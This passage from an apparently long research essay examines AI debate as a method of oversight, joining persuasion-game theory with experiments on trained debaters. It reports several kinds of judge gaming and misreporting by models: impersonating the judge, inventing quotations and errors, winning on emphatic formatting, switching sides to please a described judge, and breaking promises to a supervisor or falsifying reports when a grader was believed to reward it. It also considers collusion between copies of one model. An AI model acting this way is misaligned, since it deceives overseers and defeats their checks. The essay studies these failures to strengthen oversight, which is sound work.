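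Pooling debates also lets the judge punish a lie with more than the loss of one debate. If a model caught in a lie forfeits its wins in nine other debates, and it would have won half of them, *L* is 4.5, and the judge needs to check only 18% of claims. But the forfeited wins should not go to the opponent. If Bob gained whatever Alice lost, he would benefit from steering the judge towards a true step that looks wrong, and an honest Alice would lose far more than one debate. The judge can limit this damage by applying the extra penalty only to lies that random checks expose, and letting Bob's objections decide only who wins.

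## Whether trained models act like the debaters in the theory

Penalties and random checks deter lies only if debaters respond to rewards. Several of the earlier results also require a debater who can commit to a strategy that the judge can see. An AI model gets its strategy from training, so researchers can test these assumptions by training debaters and watching what they do.

### What training commits a model to

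Once training ends, a model's weights stay fixed and it answers thousands of questions with the same policy. That policy sets the probability of each message in each situation, which is what the theory calls a signal. Collina and colleagues therefore treated releasing a model with fixed weights as a commitment.

However, the prosecutor in Bayesian persuasion needs a policy that is both fixed and known to the judge. The judge convicts after a "guilty" result because she knows how often the investigation incriminates innocent people, and nobody can read that rate off a model's weights. The judge could estimate it from cases with known answers, but small samples give imprecise estimates. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates 43% of innocent defendants, and if the rate were 50%, a judge who knew it would acquit everyone. With 100 test cases, the judge's estimate would be off by at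 least five percentage points nearly a third of the time.

Debate training also usually reverses the order of events. In the theory, the prosecutor chooses an investigation and the judge then responds to it, but in training the developer fixes the judge first and the debater adapts. Suppose a model starts with the prosecutor's best investigation, which produces sixty convictions among a hundred defendants if the prosecutor is committed to it, and trains against a judge who always convicts on a "guilty" result. The model loses whenever it reports "innocent", so training makes such reports rarer until it calls everyone guilty. The fixed judge then convicts all hundred defendants, thirty of them correctly. A judge who adapted would ignore the reports and convict nobody.

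Training against a frozen judge is closer to Glazer and Rubinstein's game, in which the judge commits to a persuasion rule and the debater looks for the best reply. Unlike the rule in that game, though, the frozen judge's rule wasn't chosen to minimise mistakes. Bayesian persuasion fits better when a company releases a fixed model and its users learn from experience how far to trust it.

### Partial credibility

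A model might follow its usual policy in most cases but not all. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) analyzes a sender like this, who commissions a study but sometimes gets the chance to rewrite the report. The receiver can't tell when this has happened.

In the prosecutor's trial, let χ be the probability that the report gives the investigation's real result. Otherwise, the prosecutor rewrites it as "guilty". If the investigation incriminates an innocent defendant with probability *p*, the judge will convict on a "guilty" report only when

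$$(1-\chi)+\chi p\ \le\ \tfrac{3}{7}.$$

With full credibility, *p* can be as high as 3/7. If χ is 0.8, the prosecutor has to reduce *p* to 2/7 to make up for the rewritten reports, but still convicts 60% of defendants. When χ reaches 4/7, the investigation has to be perfect. Just below 4/7, no investigation can persuade the judge, and the conviction rate drops from 60% to zero.

Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin prove that a small loss of credibility can cause a sudden fall like this. In some problems, the receiver does better when the sender is less credible, because the sender compensates with a more informative study. The judge in the trial, however, is right 70% of the time whatever χ is.

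For an AI debater, χ is the share of cases in which the model behaves as it did when the judge measured it. A model that behaves well in tests could therefore be useless to a careful judge if it departs from that behaviour slightly too often in use.

### When evidence does the work of commitment

A debater who can't commit may do as well as one who can if the judge can verify the evidence. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, study a sender who learns the truth and can then make any true statement about it, however vague. The receiver chooses from a finite list of actions. The sender can get the same payoff as with commitment exactly when some best outcome under commitment meets two conditions. Each state must lead to a single action without randomization, and in every state the sender must do at least as well as by revealing everything.

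In the example with ten test results, the model announced "at least 4 passes" whenever this was true and won approval 70% of the time. Commitment would not have improved this result. Now suppose the judge requires 7.2 expected passes instead of 7. A model with commitment would win approval for every program with at least 5 passes and for 56% of those with exactly 4, a total of 65.6%. Without commitment, a model whose program had exactly 4 passes would make the winning claim every time, so the judge would stop believing it. The model's best option would then be to announce "at least 5 passes", which wins approval 60% of the time.

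With two possible verdicts, some best outcome always leaves the sender at least as well off as full disclosure. The sender also doesn't need the lottery if the states form a continuum, because the sender can set the cutoff at exactly the right state. The prosecutor's trial has only two states, so the prosecutor needs a lottery over innocent defendants, and commitment adds thirty convictions. Titova and Zhang show that chance can supply the lottery if chance determines which evidence the sender can present.

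The predictions of Bayesian persuasion can therefore hold even for a model that makes no commitment, if its evidence is finely graded and the verdict is yes or no. But the judge must be able to verify whatever the model shows, and a small budget may not be enough for that.

### Debaters who want to win

Kenton and colleagues directly tested the zero-sum motive by giving the critic, Bob, instructions that conflicted with his reward. Bob was usually prompted to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often did so, but by the end he rarely did. He used the same tactics as a Bob who was prompted to give the strongest evidence against Alice.

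Alice also learned to follow her reward rather than her instructions. When the prompt told her to give wrong answers, she did so at first, and sometimes revealed this by mentioning the instruction. Training led her back to solving the problems, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as without the misleading prompt.

These results support the assumption for models trained on a zero-sum reward, but it is less reliable for models that are only prompted to debate, some of which refuse to argue for a falsehood. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic had no training in debate and could agree with the answer, and both debaters could win, so the results are more about a helpful second opinion than about an adversary.

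If debaters care less about winning than the theory assumes, rules designed for a single dishonest debater still protect the judge. The predictions about competition are less likely to hold, because a debater has little reason to reveal everything if its opponent won't exploit omissions.

### How well they learn to win

Early experiments tested whether persuasive debaters help a judge who can't see the evidence. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the usual set-up, in which the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge hasn't seen, and can show the judge certified quotations. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped in this setting, and that it helped more when they optimised the debaters to be persuasive. Kenton and others reported weaker gains the same year on tasks where the judge could see all the material.

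*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) went further and trained the debaters. The fully trained debaters made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate, although their reward didn't depend on its accuracy. Training consultants to persuade the judge brought no such gain. But the judge was almost as accurate after hearing two consultants who couldn't see each other's arguments as after a debate, which suggests that hearing both sides mattered more than rebuttal.

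Later work let the debater write its own answers and tested whether training improved them. Answer quality matters more to a developer, who may use debate only in training and then release the model to answer questions alone.

When trained without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. Kenton and colleagues found these comments in about 90% of Alice's solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

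Bob also exploited the judge, most obviously in the early runs, where he won by writing longer critiques. The researchers responded with a word limit and a penalty that grew with each word over it. Accuracy was similar with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, but at 150 words Bob used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the game. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will usually learn to manipulate the judge unless the rules restrict them.

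With these limits, Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when she trained without Bob and 77.3% when she trained on the true answers. The larger benefit was that her accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. Without Bob, it declined, and a developer with no answer key wouldn't have known when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues matched versions of Alice and Bob from different points in training, and found no clear progress by Bob after about 25% of it or by Alice after about 40%. Bob was capable of more, since he learned to classify Alice's solutions well when he was rewarded for classifying them correctly, but he improved only slowly when he was rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth.

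They contrast their results with a concurrent experiment that used easier problems and limited the debaters' private reasoning to 768 tokens. The model that wrote the solutions became more accurate, but its critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge's verdicts got worse. Solutions can improve even as verdicts get worse. If the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, training still favours correct solutions, even though the judge rejects most of them.

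Evidence on whether the critic needs training is mixed. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment that imitated training by choosing the best of several attempts. Adding a critic made the answers more accurate, but optimising the critic added little. In Kenton and colleagues' own preliminary runs, an untrained critic was no better than no critic. One possible explanation is that Alice needs to train for a long time to find the weaknesses of a critic that never changes.

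Smaller models may fail to learn the game at all. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on prover-estimator debate, using questions about long passages. They trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities and rewarded the prover for finding the estimator's mistakes. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend, and its sample estimates were close to 50%. The prover barely changed during training, and the smaller claims it produced often had little to do with the original claim.

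Guan and Hou conclude that training may be unable to find an equilibrium that is good in theory. The warning is fair, but their experiment is weak evidence about larger models. Their abstract also describes agents that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with how little their prover learned.

Together, these experiments suggest that debaters are good at finding a judge's weak points but less good at finding the best honest argument. When debaters don't argue optimally, bad cases get past the judge less often than the theory predicts, but good cases lose more often. In the five-fact debate, for example, Alice can open with the wrong fact and lose when she should have won. Guarantees that hold against every possible dishonest strategy still apply, as long as the honest debater can carry out the strategy they assume it will use.

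### Debaters of unequal skill

Most of the theoretical models assume that either side can make the best case its evidence allows. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this with four language models and 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. They first asked each model every question five times to find its usual view, and dropped questions where rewording changed an answer. The models then debated one another, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

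All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own view. They also differed in skill, and OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its simultaneous debates. When the debaters took turns, whoever spoke second had a significant advantage in five of the six pairings. The assumption of equal skill therefore fails between models and between speaking positions. It fails even between two copies of one model, because both hold the same view and only one can argue for it.

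Carro and colleagues see this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But their questions had no agreed answers, so they measured the advantage of arguing for what the model believes, which may not be true. Debate can therefore be least reliable on questions where the model is mistaken. Suppose the debater who argues for what both copies of the model believe wins 60% of the time. If the belief is right on 80% of questions, the correct side wins 56% of debates. If it is right on only 40%, the correct side wins 48%, which is worse than a coin toss.

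The critic's skill relative to the judge's also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compared debate with consultancy in five pairings of a stronger debater and a weaker judge. The consultant wrote and defended its own answer rather than arguing for an assigned side. The table shows how much the critic improved a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, and in what share of its correct verdicts the judge worked through the problem itself.

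| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from the critic, in points | Judge's own checking, without and with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | logic | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | logic | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

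The small changes in the last two rows are not statistically significant. In those pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it could add little. In the other pairings, the critic was better than the judge, and the judge's score came within 3 points of the critic's. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

Five pairings are too few to separate the critic's advantage from general ability. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a post that adds a mathematics task, instead describes the requirement as a minimum level of capability for the judge.

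Further rounds of argument made almost no difference in the three pairings where debate helped. The judge gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time with or without the rebuttals. Rebuttals did help during training when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, although it isn't clear why. Bob had learned to invent quotations, and Alice replied with bold type, capital letters and accusations. The predictions about replies may therefore matter most when the judge is weak.

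Unequal skill most harms rules that measure how much each side could have said. In the minimum-wage debate, the side with 32 cases lost to the side with 8 only 0.2% of the time under the random ranking. If the economist with more cases finds only 12 of them and the rival finds all 8, the economist with more cases loses 12% of the time. The judge can have two models swap sides and repeat the debate, which cancels differences between the models but not the advantage of arguing for a shared belief. Rules in which the judge makes random checks don't depend on the opponent's skill.

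### Debaters who might cooperate

A zero-sum reward discourages collusion because Bob loses whatever Alice gains from a false verdict. However, one model often plays both roles, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. If that model were disposed to get the judge to accept a certain answer, it might argue less forcefully as Bob.

Kenton and colleagues came close to testing this when they prompted both players to mislead a weakened judge. They told Alice to give wrong answers and Bob to bring about the wrong verdict, so Bob was supposed to defend Alice when she was wrong. If both had followed their prompts, they would have worked together to get false answers accepted.

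The reward ended this arrangement, and Alice's accuracy peaked at roughly the same level as in an ordinary debate. But Bob still invented mistakes in her arithmetic, and the judge's verdicts were less reliable. Kenton and colleagues call prompted misbehaviour a mild test and leave learned misbehaviour to future work. No one has tested whether two copies would cooperate towards a goal they had acquired in training.

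If they did, the judge would in effect face a single debater. Cross-examination would fail because Bob wouldn't name the faulty step, and competition would no longer lead to full revelation. The results for a lone debater would still hold. For the two-step argument, the judge's lowest possible error with one check would rise from zero back to 9%.

### What debaters know about the judge

In the theory, debaters know the judge's rule before they argue, whereas a model learns during training what the judge actually rewards, including the judge's mistakes. The model Alice, for example, learned to impersonate the judge without being told that this would work. When Kenton and colleagues trained Alice on only a fifth of the problems, its ability to please the judge carried over to new problems better than its ability to solve them. They suggest that this is because a judge's weaknesses are much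 the same from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific.

Models also act on what they are told about a judge, even if it is false. Before some debates, Carro and colleagues described a judge whose outlook clashed with the model's own view and let the model choose a side. The models often switched to the side that suited the described judge. The judge's actual instructions were to be objective and mentioned no such outlook.

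Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested how beliefs about what a grader rewards affect models at different stages of training. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), explains how they gave two copies of each version opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the automated grader rewarded finishing a task regardless of the consequences while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted.

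Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. Copies of a late version broke the promise 87% of the time if they believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they believed it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A test that tempted models to falsify reports showed the same pattern.

The researchers also tested harmless preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, later versions followed the grader more often when it disagreed with users or with OpenAI's leadership. Their choices between two other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed much less. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others, and none of the models was a debater. Still, the results suggest that a heavily trained debater will act on its own understanding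 of the judge's rule.

They also weaken the case for treating a model's test record as a commitment. A model that keeps its promises because it believes the grader rewards honesty may stop if that belief changes. The judge would then be relying on behaviour measured when the model held a different belief.

A model may not believe an announced rule. Højmark and colleagues did not state the grader's preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve them or treat them as a test. A debater that ignores the announcement can't use the five-fact table or the random highlights, since both require it to choose its argument with the rule in mind. Random checks can still discourage lies through the reward alone if the judge makes them often enough during training that lying loses more reward than it gains.
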